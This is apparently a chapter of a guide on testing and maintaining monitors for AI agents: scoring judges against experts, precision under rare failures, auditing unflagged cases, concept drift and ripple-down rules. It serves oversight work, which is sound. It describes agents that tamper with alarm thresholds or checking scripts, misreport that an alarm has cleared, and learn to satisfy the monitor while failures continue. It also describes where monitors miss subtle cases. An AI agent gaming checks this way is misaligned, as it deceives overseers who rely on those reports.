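### Matching the experts on unseen cases

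The second test needs cases that were not used to build the monitor or write its prompt. In *Skill Coverage* (2026), two people label a sample of agent trajectories, and the researchers compare an LLM judge with them before freezing the judge's prompt and applying it to the full set. If someone edits the prompt after the test, the result applies only to the old version of the monitor.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to score the monitor. In the banking data, a judge that always answered "met" would be right 66.3% of the time without finding any faults. If one trajectory in 1,000 is bad, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. Dücker and colleagues instead calculated F1 for the unmet criteria, which gives a judge that always answers "met" a score of 0. Their own judge, an agent that opens the files and decides what to check, scored 0.864. The strongest existing judge scored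 0.852 and cost five times as much to run.

### Expert agreement as a practical ceiling

Once a monitor agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other, their labels give little guidance for further tuning. Where the monitor and an expert still disagree, other experts would probably be split on many of the cases too, so the labels can't show which of the two is right.

A monitor can exceed this ceiling. Suppose that every case has a right answer, and that two experts each find it 90% of the time and make independent mistakes. They will agree on 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A perfect monitor would agree with either expert on 90% of cases, which is more often than the experts agree with each other, but it would still appear to be wrong on one case in ten.

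A team can check whether the monitor is more accurate than the experts if the team later learns the outcome, such as whether a backup restores. Suppose the engineer and the monitor both judge repairs to 200 backups. The team then tries to restore them all and finds that the engineer judged 170 repairs correctly and the monitor 180. If their mistakes are independent, they agreed on only 78% of the repairs. Had the team measured only agreement, the monitor would have looked mediocre, even though it was more accurate than the engineer. Goldberg could show that the models were more accurate than the psychologists only by checking both against the patients' diagnoses. No later event will settle whether a workaround was acceptable, so the experts remain the standard for that question.

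Experts can also change their minds when a monitor's output shows them something they missed. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built an LLM judge called the Universal Verifier, which decides whether an agent has completed a task on the web. Annotators labelled 106 trajectories and then saw the verifier's verdicts and reasons. They reversed 16.6% of their own labels for whether the task had succeeded, nearly all from success to failure. One annotator became more cautious about "rewarding plausibility over verified completion".

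Many of the reversals were probably corrections, but in some cases annotators may have deferred to the verifier because it sounded confident. The paper's main claim, that the verifier agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, depends on these reversals. The verifier's kappa with the annotators was 0.39 before they saw its reasoning and 0.58 afterward, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 between people. A team should score its monitor against labels that experts gave without seeing its output, and use a second look only to find mistakes in the gold set.

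### How coded checks and LLM judges compare with experts

The best-known comparison on agent trajectories is by Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*. Six experts labelled 1,302 trajectories from web agents, and the researchers compared these labels with 12 LLM judges and with the coded checks that came with the tasks. In this table, precision is the share of trajectories marked as successful that the experts also considered successful, and recall is the share of real successes that the method recognised:

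| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Coded checks | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, the most precise LLM judge | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, the LLM judge with the highest recall | 64.3% | 89.8% |

The coded checks could fail a correct answer because of its wording. When a user asked for the national park closest to Maine's largest city, an agent answered correctly in a full sentence, but the check accepted only the words "Acadia National Park". The LLM judges credited agents with actions they hadn't taken. One agent was asked to buy a box of cereal and only put it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. Judges also repeated agents' false claims about what was on the screen.

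A monitor that looks for failures misses one whenever it marks a failed trajectory as a success. The judges were even worse at identifying unnecessary actions by an agent that could cause side effects, a task closer to most monitors' work. When GPT-4o mini reported such actions, it was right only about 7% of the time.

The experts' labels weren't perfect either. A second annotator agreed with the first on 89.3% of a subset. Rosset's team re-examined 30 trajectories that the experts had called successful and judged 8 of them failures under its own guidelines.

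The judges in *AgentRewardBench* used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models do better on some questions. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked people and models to assess each step of an agent's work on a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost as good as people at recognising when the agent had completed part of the task (an F1 of 94.3, compared with 97.6). It was much worse than people at judging whether a part was possible at all (61.9, compared with 91.6). People judged a part impossible in 15.3% of cases, and the model did so in only 5.1%. Giving the model more time to reason made its judgements more optimistic.

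The Universal Verifier has the opposite bias. It wrongly passed only 1% of failed trajectories in one dataset and 8% in another, but it rejected nearly a third of the trajectories that people considered successful. A developer who wants clean training examples might accept that, but a monitor with the same bias would raise false alarms on nearly a third of good work.

Coded checks can do better than they did in *AgentRewardBench* if they read the right evidence. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared coded checks and an LLM judge with human verdicts on 120 desktop tasks. The checks agreed with the human verdict on 113 tasks and the judge on 95. The judge worked from screenshots, in which two words in one spreadsheet cell can look like one word in each of two cells, while the checks read the file itself. But the checks had already been through rounds of repair, and before those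 they agreed with people on about 85% of tasks. The researchers had also left out tasks that code couldn't check reliably.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 trajectories that coded checks had marked as failures, and found that 23 of the verdicts were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had succeeded, and in 7 the task was broken. None of the wrong verdicts came from the 24 business-software tasks whose checks read specific database records.

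### Precision when bad cases are rare

A monitor that does well on a test set may still bury its users in false alarms. Suppose a monitor has 95% recall and wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases. On a test set with 100 concerning cases and 100 harmless ones, it raises 95 true alarms and one false one. Real traffic might contain 100 concerning cases in 100,000:

| | Cases | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Concerning | 100 | 95 |
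| Harmless | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,094 |

Precision falls from 99% to 95 / 1,094, or 8.7%. At five minutes each, reviewing the flags would take about 91 hours.

That may still be worthwhile, because a flagged case is about 87 times as likely to be concerning as a random one. But reviewers who see eleven false alarms in every twelve flags may stop reading carefully. To make half the flags correct at the same recall, the team would need to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.1%. Below that point, a small change in the false-positive rate affects precision much more than catching the last few bad cases does.

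### The rule of three

Small tests can't show that a false-positive rate is this low. A monitor with a true false-positive rate of 2% would still have about a 5% chance (0.98¹⁵⁰) of raising no false alarms on 150 harmless cases. So a test with that result gives reasonable confidence that the rate is below 2%, but not that it is much lower. In general, if an error never occurs in *n* independent cases, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*, an approximation known as the rule of three.

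A 2% false-alarm rate would mean 1,998 false alarms in the traffic above and a precision of 4.5%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the team would need to run the monitor on about 3,000 harmless cases without a false alarm. These cases should come from real traffic, because 3,000 variations on the same backup repair would reveal little about how the monitor handles login bugs. The nuclear classifier's test probably had only about 80 harmless prompts.

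Harmless cases are fairly easy to collect. The team can run the monitor on live traffic without acting on its output and have experts read what it flags. The experts can count nearly all the false positives directly, and because bad cases are so rare, the team can estimate the false-positive rate without labeling the rest of the traffic.

### The MagicSchool study

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers and pupils, dealt with false alarms. The company uses a separate LLM judge for each type of failure, such as mishandling a pupil in crisis, praising too much or breaking off mid-answer. The judges send responses to analysts rather than blocking them, and the analysts decide whether to change the product.

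In six months, the LLM judges flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second LLM judge could not confirm 94% of those failures. Once, a new version of the model behind the factual-accuracy judge cut the pass rate from 97% to 11% in a day, and the staff had to spend time working out that only the measurement had changed.

The team revised 21 judges in three ways. It ran many of them up to five times on each case and raised an alarm only if the response failed every run. The runs stopped at the first pass, which kept costs low, and split verdicts went into a lower-priority record. The team also chose the best model for each judge. Finally, it loosened the rubrics so that a response failed only for a clear and serious problem. For example, the old rubric for excessive praise could fail a response for three admiring phrases. The new one fails a response only if it has at least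 five and the praise visibly crowds out the teaching.

To measure the effect, the team used 2,482 invented requests with ordinary AI responses, along with 570 planted failures that any judge ought to catch:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Correct flags | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Planted failures caught, by judge | 73–100% | 100% |

The number of correct flags rose because the team had also made some rubrics stricter about important failures.

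The improvement is too large to dismiss, but the exact figures are uncertain. The team chose its settings using the same 2,482 cases, so the results on new cases may be worse. People checked all 88 of the later flags, but the team used fixed rules to dismiss some of the 4,002 earlier flags. All the cases were synthetic, so precision on real traffic could be quite different from 49%.

The study also can't separate the effects of the three changes. In an early trial on three of the most critical judges, requiring three failing runs instead of one cut flags by about 40%. That suggests many of the false alarms were systematic, since a judge that misapplies its rubric will make the same mistake every time. The reading-level judge went from flagging 11.3% of cases to none while using only a single run. Rohlfs and colleagues think the rubric changes helped most.

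Five other judges, which had to check whether a response followed all the instructions in a conversation, never became good enough to use. Even their best versions flagged between 2% and 21% of cases. The company now plans to build separate judges for the instructions that matter most. A team that wants one monitor to enforce a whole policy manual would probably have the same trouble.

### What planted failures cannot show

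Planted failures are a good safeguard against softening a rubric too far. The team rejected one proposed version of the student-safety rubric after it passed a response that helped a distressed pupil with schoolwork but ignored the distress.

But the MagicSchool failures were blatant by design. People confirmed each one, several LLM judges had to agree, and the team dropped anything borderline. The set therefore consists largely of failures that LLM judges could already recognise. Catching all of them says little about subtle failures, and the unanimous rule could make those much easier to miss. Here is what would happen if a judge's runs were independent:

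| Type of case | Flagged by one run | Flagged by all five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 10% | 0.001% |
| Subtle failure | 70% | 17% |
| Blatant failure | 99% | 95% |

On these figures, the unanimous rule almost eliminates false alarms and still catches nearly every planted failure, but recall on subtle failures falls from 70% to 17%. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure recall on moderate or borderline failures, and say the rule would be wrong for a system that has to block harmful content.

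Some of the softer criteria would also be dangerous in a monitor for agents. Six of the MagicSchool rubrics apply only when a problem dominates the response. That makes sense for excessive praise, but an agent can break a backup with one edit in a 200-step trajectory.

Some samples were small, even for blatant failures. One judge caught all 12 of its planted cases, which is compatible with a true capture rate as low as 73.5%. The largest set had 79 cases and gives a lower limit of 95.4%.

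A team can learn more by planting failures that range from easy to hard to detect. It could start with a trajectory that the engineer stopped and keep removing the most obvious remaining sign of trouble until the monitor no longer flags it. The engineer would have to confirm that each version is still unacceptable. This test shows how obvious a known trick has to be for the monitor to catch it, but it can't reveal a trick that nobody thought to plant.

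### Auditing unflagged cases

Experts have to read a random sample of the cases the monitor didn't flag to find out what it misses in practice. Checking only the flagged cases measures precision but not recall. Dong and colleagues had the reverse problem. They looked only at trajectories marked as failures, so they couldn't estimate how many of the reported successes were wrong.

Suppose that the monitor flags 1,094 of 100,000 trajectories and reviewers confirm 95 of the flags. Experts then read 1,000 of the 98,906 unflagged trajectories and find two bad ones:

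- Estimated missed cases: 2/1,000 × 98,906 ≈ 198
- Estimated recall: 95 / (95 + 198) ≈ 32%

This estimate is very rough because the sample contained only two bad cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 24 missed cases to about 710, so recall could be from 12% to 80%. That still shows that the monitor's recall is below the 95% it achieved in testing.

A monitor can have low recall even if an audit finds no misses. If the experts find nothing in 1,000 trajectories, then by the rule of three, the miss rate could still be as high as 0.3%. That would be 297 missed cases, and recall could be as low as 24%. Showing that recall is at least 80% would take about 12,000 trajectories with no bad ones among them. Few teams can read that many at once, but they can read some every week and combine the results, as long as neither the monitor nor the traffic changes much.

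The team can make better use of its experts by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Say that 5,000 of the unflagged trajectories scored just below the monitor's threshold. Experts read 500 of these and find four bad ones, then read 500 of the other 93,906 and find none. Each group has to be scaled up separately:

4/500 × 5,000 + 0/500 × 93,906 = 40 missed cases

Treating the 1,000 trajectories as one random sample would give 396, nearly ten times as many. However, by the rule of three, the larger group could still contain up to 563 missed cases, and any trick that the monitor doesn't recognise at all would be in that group.

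The results of a first audit can also guide the next one. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) counts misses and false positives separately in records labelled by an AI model. In one pilot audit of 350 records, people found 62 misses and 8 false positives, so the next step was to sample unflagged records. After the researchers added a rule about location, the errors were more balanced, and the next step was to sample both flagged and unflagged records.

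Auditors shouldn't know which trajectories the monitor flagged. An auditor who expects only harmless cases will read them less carefully, so the team should mix in some flagged ones and hide the monitor's verdicts. The team can also add a few trajectories it knows are bad to measure how often auditors miss them. If auditors catch only 80% of these, the number of bad trajectories the monitor missed is probably about a quarter higher than the audit's estimate.

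## How elicited knowledge goes stale and how to keep it current

A monitor that passes its tests can get worse without anyone changing it. Suppose it flags agents that open the checking script before the backup job. The company later switches to an agent that reads every file in the folder before doing anything, whether or not it goes on to cheat. The monitor still detects the order correctly, but the order no longer separates bad repairs from good ones.

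This is an example of concept drift, a change over time in the relation between a case's features and its correct label. A monitor can also lose accuracy when that relation stays the same, for instance when it is applied to kinds of tasks that were previously rare.

### Five causes and their symptoms

| Cause | Example | Typical symptom |
|---|---|---|
| The policy changes | Agents may now edit checking scripts if the user approves | From one date on, reviewers overturn flags from the same criterion |
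| The traffic changes | Customers start giving the agent spreadsheets | Errors cluster in the new tasks, while accuracy on the old ones holds |
| A new model replaces the old one | The new agent reads every file first | Accuracy jumps or drops on the day of the switch, even on the same tasks |
| The monitor's verdicts enter the model's training | The agent learns to produce whatever the monitor accepts | Flags become rarer, but random audits find as many bad cases as before |
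| The field's knowledge moves on | Engineers discover that a backup can restore cleanly and still lack recent data | Experts reject old cases that they once accepted |

Some signs of stale knowledge can have other causes. Experts' standards can shift just from grading, so they may change their verdict on an old case even if the field has learned nothing new. A monitor's precision can fall because its knowledge is out of date, but it also falls when bad cases become rarer.

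A team can usually separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. Suppose the monitor agreed with the engineer on 95% of trajectories in January but only 85% in June, after the company added a new agent and new customers. The engineer first relabels 200 of the January trajectories without seeing the old labels. If the new labels match the old ones as often as the engineer's hidden repeats normally do, the engineer's standard hasn't changed. The team then gives January's tasks to the new agent, and the engineer labels the results. If the monitor agrees with 86% of those labels, the new agent is probably responsible for most of the drop. If it agrees with 94%, the new customers' tasks probably are. With 200 trajectories, these percentages could be off by three to five points, so the method works only for large changes.

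### Half the rules in a year

Builders of early expert systems hardly planned for any of this. They expected a thorough analysis at the start to capture everything in the expert's head (Richards, 2009, *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*).

XCON, one of the best-known expert systems, showed how wrong this was. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used it to check customers' orders and work out how the parts fitted together. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that after seven years it had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or around 60 a week. XCON still performed well enough, but it was getting harder to change, and Digital was writing a successor in a new language designed to make maintenance easier.

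Not all of those changes were made because knowledge had gone out of date. *The Formative Years*, by XCON's creator, McDermott, reports that in April 1979 an early version, then called R1, could configure simple orders with about 250 rules. Experts then reviewed its output and explained its mistakes, and by the end of September it had about 750 rules. Most of the new rules dealt with special situations that had existed all along. The yearly figure of 50% probably includes both late discoveries like these and changes required by new products.

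Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*, warns that written knowledge may keep requiring revision even when its subject is stable, and cites an expert system that always needed one more important change. A steady trickle of corrections to a monitor is therefore normal, and a sudden cluster of them is better evidence that something outside the monitor has changed.

### GARVAN-ES1 and ten years of thyroid tests

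The system Menzies cites is GARVAN-ES1, which interpreted thyroid tests at a Sydney hospital from 1984 and handled about 6,000 cases a year. It grew to about 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses. The rules interacted, so correcting one could change the diagnosis of patients the expert wasn't thinking about, and staff could add only about two rules a day.

Compton and Jansen traced the difficulty to how experts talk. In their view, experts justify why a decision is correct rather than report how they reached it, and the justification varies with the context. It is accurate enough for the case in front of them but causes problems when a programmer turns it into a rule for every case. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people's stated reasons often aren't the real causes of their choices, but it is more hopeful, since a justification can be useful if the system records the case it was given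 for.

The hospital's records also provide a rare measurement of how fast clinical rules decay. Gaines and Compton, in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, divided 43,472 cases from late 1979 to early 1990 into eight successive periods of equal size. A program learned a set of rules from each period, and they tested every set on all the other periods. The table gives the percentage of wrong diagnoses:

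| Rules learned from | Errors in the next period | Errors in the last period | Errors in the first period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 4.3 | 12.3 | – |
| Period 2 | 5.7 | 11.7 | 6.0 |
| Period 3 | 8.2 | 11.8 | 14.1 |
| Period 4 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 12.2 |
| Period 5 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 21.2 |
| Period 6 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 21.6 |
| Period 7 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 22.2 |

Errors from the period 1 rules nearly tripled by the last period. The period 5 rules didn't decay over the next three periods, so age alone did little harm. Gaines and Compton link the worst spell, in 1984, to changes the hospital made to its procedures when it began developing the expert system. Most yearly reviews of the rules would have been unnecessary, and the one that was needed might have come up to a year late.

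The last column shows that newer rules do badly on old cases. Rules from period 7 misdiagnosed 22% of the first period's patients, so a test set from 1980 would have made a good system for 1989 look bad.

A program learned these rules, so the experts' own rules might have decayed faster or slower. The figures also don't show how much of the change came from the patients and tests, and how much from the way the hospital made diagnoses. Thyroid disease changes slowly, whereas a company may replace its AI agent several times a year.

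### Criteria that everything meets

A criterion can be correct and still stop being useful. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) analysed the scores of 30 Korean essays, six by school pupils and 24 by four language models. Three undergraduates studying Korean language and literature had marked every essay against 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The models' essays averaged 71.8 points and the pupils' 53.4.

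Three readers each rated the models' 24 essays. They gave the maximum score for spelling norms in all 72 ratings and for a suitably formal style in 70. These two criteria accounted for 45% of the models' lead over the pupils, but they were almost useless for telling a good model essay from a bad one.

The pupils had the highest average, or tied for it, on both creativity criteria and on natural Korean phrasing. Readers barely agreed on these three criteria, with single-reader figures between 0.09 and 0.19 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The criteria that were easy to apply no longer separated the models' essays. These three might still do so, but they weren't yet clear enough to use. A team would therefore need to conduct new interviews rather than move points from spelling to them.

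The sample is very small, and while scoring each essay, the readers also recorded whether they thought a model had written it, which could have influenced the scores. The data also come from a single point in time, so they don't show the criteria becoming less effective. But older models made more mistakes in spelling and grammar, so any rubric that rewards correct form is likely to become less effective as models improve.

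A team can detect this problem by measuring the share *p* of outputs that meet each yes-or-no criterion. The criterion separates a random pair of outputs with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 50% when half of the outputs meet it and only 4% when 98% do. In a reward, a criterion that every answer meets gives the model no training signal, but the model might lose that quality during training if the criterion is deleted. It is safer to keep it as a minimum requirement, preferably one that a program can check, and use the experts' time elsewhere.

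### Ripple-down rules

Compton and Jansen's answer to GARVAN-ES1's problems was to store each justification together with its context. In their method, ripple-down rules, an expert corrects a rule by adding an exception to it and never edits the rule itself. It works like this:

1. The program starts from a default verdict. If a rule's condition holds for the case, the program goes on to that rule's exceptions, and if it doesn't, the program tries the next rule at the same level. The last rule whose condition held gives the verdict.
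2. When an expert rejects a verdict, the program finds the rule responsible and shows the new case beside the stored case that originally prompted that rule. It lists the features on which the two differ.
3. The expert picks one or more features that the new case has and the stored case lacks. These become the condition of a new rule, which gives the correct verdict.
4. The program attaches the new rule as an exception at that point and stores the new case with it.

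In one of Gaines and Compton's thyroid examples, the same rule applied to two patients who needed different diagnoses. The expert chose one of three relevant differences between them, that the new patient was sick, and never had to say what the diagnosis requires in general.

For AI agents, the default could be to clear a trajectory. The engineer then rejects three verdicts in turn:

- The program clears the backup repair, trajectory A in the repertory grid. The engineer says that the agent ran no independent test after its last change, and this becomes rule 1.
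- Rule 1 flags trajectory E, in which an agent deleted old log files with permission and saw the disk alarm clear. The engineer accepts E, because its agent looked at what was failing before it looked at the alarm, and A's agent did the reverse. This becomes rule 2.
- In a new trajectory, G, the agent first looks at a slow payment job, then raises the threshold of the alarm and reports that the alarm has cleared. Rules 1 and 2 both hold, so the program clears G. The engineer compares G with E and points out that E's agent left the alarm's settings alone. This becomes rule 3.

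| Rule | When the program tries it | Condition | Verdict | Stored case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Always | None | Clear | – |
| 1 | Always | No independent test after the last change | Flag | A |
| 2 | If rule 1 holds | Looked at what was failing before the check | Clear | E |
| 3 | If rule 2 holds | Changed the settings of the check or alarm | Flag | G |

The program now flags G, because rule 3 is the last one that holds. It still clears E, where rule 3 fails, and flags A, where rule 2 fails. Adding rule 3 couldn't have affected A, because the program never reaches rule 3 when rule 2 fails. The new rule could only change the verdict on cases that rule 2 used to clear. If there are many of those, rule 3's condition has to exclude the ones that rule 2 cleared correctly, or the engineer has to write another rule for them.

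This protection means the engineer may have to add the same condition in more than one place. Suppose another agent raises an alarm's threshold and also tests its repair properly. Rule 1 doesn't hold, so the program clears the trajectory without trying rule 3. If the same condition keeps turning up in different branches, it should probably have its own rule near the top.

When an expert insists that two cases differ but can't find the difference in the list, the list lacks a cue, which the expert can add. Gaines and Compton point out that a program learning from a fixed set of features can't add a missing cue. These moments are among the most useful in elicitation because they show which two cases to discuss in the next interview.

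When experts rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 in this form, they wrote about ten rules an hour instead of two a day, though part of that gain may have come from rebuilding a system whose answers were already known. In a test on 1,514 later cases, the experts' 550 rules had an error rate of 2.8%, compared with 2.3% for 195 rules that a program had learned from 8,000 cases. Gaines and Compton suggest starting with experts, when there are few cases and nobody is sure which features matter, and letting a program learn the rules once there is enough data.

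### PEIRS and its successors

The first big test in daily use was PEIRS, which wrote comments on blood tests and other laboratory results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, reports that a trainee pathologist built about 200 rules before the system went into service. The system eventually had about 2,000 rules. PEIRS commented on about 100 of the roughly 500 reports the laboratory sent out each day. A pathologist checked each comment and corrected the wrong ones as part of the normal job, without a programmer's help.

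PEIRS failed because the hospital installed a new information system that couldn't send it cases or receive its comments, not because its knowledge went stale. A monitor for AI agents likewise depends on the format of the logs, and a supplier could change that format overnight.

Pacific Knowledge Systems, the company that grew out of PEIRS, has published figures on how long upkeep takes. Experts added 3,000 rules to one of its systems over eight years, spending about 28 hours in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year, for a total of at most about 100 hours. According to the appendix, Paul Compton, one of the method's inventors, holds a small share in the company.

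A monitoring team shouldn't expect to need so little time. The 100 hours cover only writing the rules. Pathologists were already reading the reports, so finding the mistakes took no extra work, but no human reads most trajectories. Laboratory results also arrive as numbers, whereas a program or language model has to extract a feature like "looked at what was failing before the check" from a log, and may get it wrong. The method also doesn't address mistakes that nobody notices, such as a bad repair that the monitor clears.

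### Warnings about unfamiliar cases

In *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, Compton, Preston and colleagues tried to make such mistakes easier to notice. For every path through the rules, their program records the values it has seen for each feature, or the range if the feature is a number. It warns when a new case falls outside that record. If the expert then accepts the verdict, the program adds the new value to the record and stops warning about it.

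For example, rule 2 might have cleared only trajectories of fewer than 300 steps in which the agent used a command line. The program would warn the first time rule 2 cleared a 900-step trajectory, or one in which the agent used a web browser. The verdict may well be right, but no expert has confirmed it for a case like that.

When the researchers rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand, the program warned about every case it got wrong, but it also gave unnecessary warnings in about 40% of cases. A larger study tested the method on chess endings, noughts and crosses and thyroid tests, using a program in place of the expert. The warnings caught many of the errors but not all. One reason is that the method checks each feature separately, so it can miss a new combination of familiar features, such as a long trajectory that involves a web browser.

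Experts can't read 40% of 100,000 trajectories a day, so the team could pass unfamiliar cases to a more expensive LLM judge and send experts a sample. The number of warnings should fall as the record fills up, so a sudden rise suggests that the traffic or the agent has changed.

### A maintenance routine

The team should keep two test sets. One stays fixed, with the same cases and the same labels. The other consists of recent trajectories that experts have just labelled, and the team replaces it every month or so. Comparing the two helps to locate a problem:

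| Fixed set | Refreshed set | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | No sign of staleness in the kinds of case tested |
| Steady | Worse | The cases or the experts' standards have changed |
| Worse | Worse | The monitor itself has changed |
| Worse | Steady | An update has fitted the monitor to current cases at the expense of old ones |

A monitor can change without the team's knowledge if it relies on another company's model, as MagicSchool's factual-accuracy judge did. Running the fixed set before accepting a new version would reveal such a change immediately. The result in the last row of the table isn't always a problem, as the thyroid rules from period 7 show; it depends on whether the old cases could still occur.

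Random audits of unflagged trajectories should continue for as long as the monitor runs, and they have to start again from zero when a new agent arrives. Even if a team has read 3,000 of the old agent's trajectories over 12 weeks without finding a miss, those trajectories no longer count as evidence. It makes sense to save some of the experts' hours for the weeks after a switch to a new agent.

Audits are slow, so the team also needs an alarm that goes off within days. An easy way to build one is to run two different monitors, such as an expert rubric and a learned classifier, and track how often they disagree. Suppose they normally disagree on 200 of 10,000 trajectories a week, or 2%. If trajectories were independent, chance would move that number by about 14 in a typical week, so 260 disagreements would be worth investigating. Real trajectories often come in batches of near-duplicates,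 so the team should base the threshold on how much the number has varied in past weeks. The alarm won't work if both monitors go wrong in the same way, which is likely if they use the same underlying model.

Every criterion should have a named owner and a review date. The owner keeps a short record of what the criterion is meant to protect, which cases prompted it, who supplied it and which agent it came from. Without this record, people who inherit the monitor will be afraid to delete any criteria. *Tacit Signal Infrastructure* (Yuan, 2026) proposes a new profession, the "Cognitive Operations Manager", whose duties would include expert validation and calibration. The paper gives no data to support this, and a small team could divide the criteria among its engineers instead.

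The review date should depend on the criterion. A criterion that describes a particular agent's habit is due for review when that agent is no longer used, regardless of the schedule. A criterion that hasn't flagged anything for a year may be obsolete, or it may guard against something rare and serious. The owner can test whether it still works by planting a case it should catch.

Most repairs need only an edit or an exception, but some call for another interview:

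- An expert rejects a verdict and can't say how the case differs from the stored one.
- Nearly every output meets a criterion, but experts still prefer some of them to others.
- One rule has collected so many exceptions that it is wrong more often than right.
- Experts who used to agree on a criterion have started to disagree, and hidden repeats show that they aren't just being careless.
- A new agent does something that no existing criterion describes.

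These interviews can be much shorter than the first ones because the team already has the two or three trajectories that caused the problem, and an expert can compare them in half an hour.

### Which knowledge lasts longest

None of these studies compared how quickly different kinds of knowledge go out of date, so the evidence is indirect. Details of particular products seem to go out of date fastest. XCON's rules covered which parts fit into which cabinets, and half of them changed in a year. A criterion that mentions commands or phrases one agent often uses will probably go out of date about as quickly.

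Knowledge of what something is supposed to be seems to last longer. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes an IBM project that cleaned up Indian street addresses with several methods. The methods did about equally well on addresses from the area that had supplied the examples, but ripple-down rules did much better than the others on addresses from the whole of India, presumably because the people who wrote them understood what an address is. The account comes from advocates of the method and involves a change of place rather than time, but new regions and new years cause the same kind of difficulty. The requirement that a backup must restore the data should likewise stay valid longer than any list of the ways agents avoid testing backups.

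In the 1980s, rules about thyroid physiology went wrong when the hospital changed its procedures, even though the physiology stayed the same. Even a criterion about something permanent depends on records that people can reorganise. The Garvan cases stayed useful longer than any of the rules, and researchers used them to test the original system, the hand-built ripple-down rules and several programs that learned their own rules. A team that keeps its labelled trajectories in full, with each expert's reasons and the date, can later rebuild its monitor in a form that doesn't exist yet, although an expert will have to check whether the old labels are still correct.
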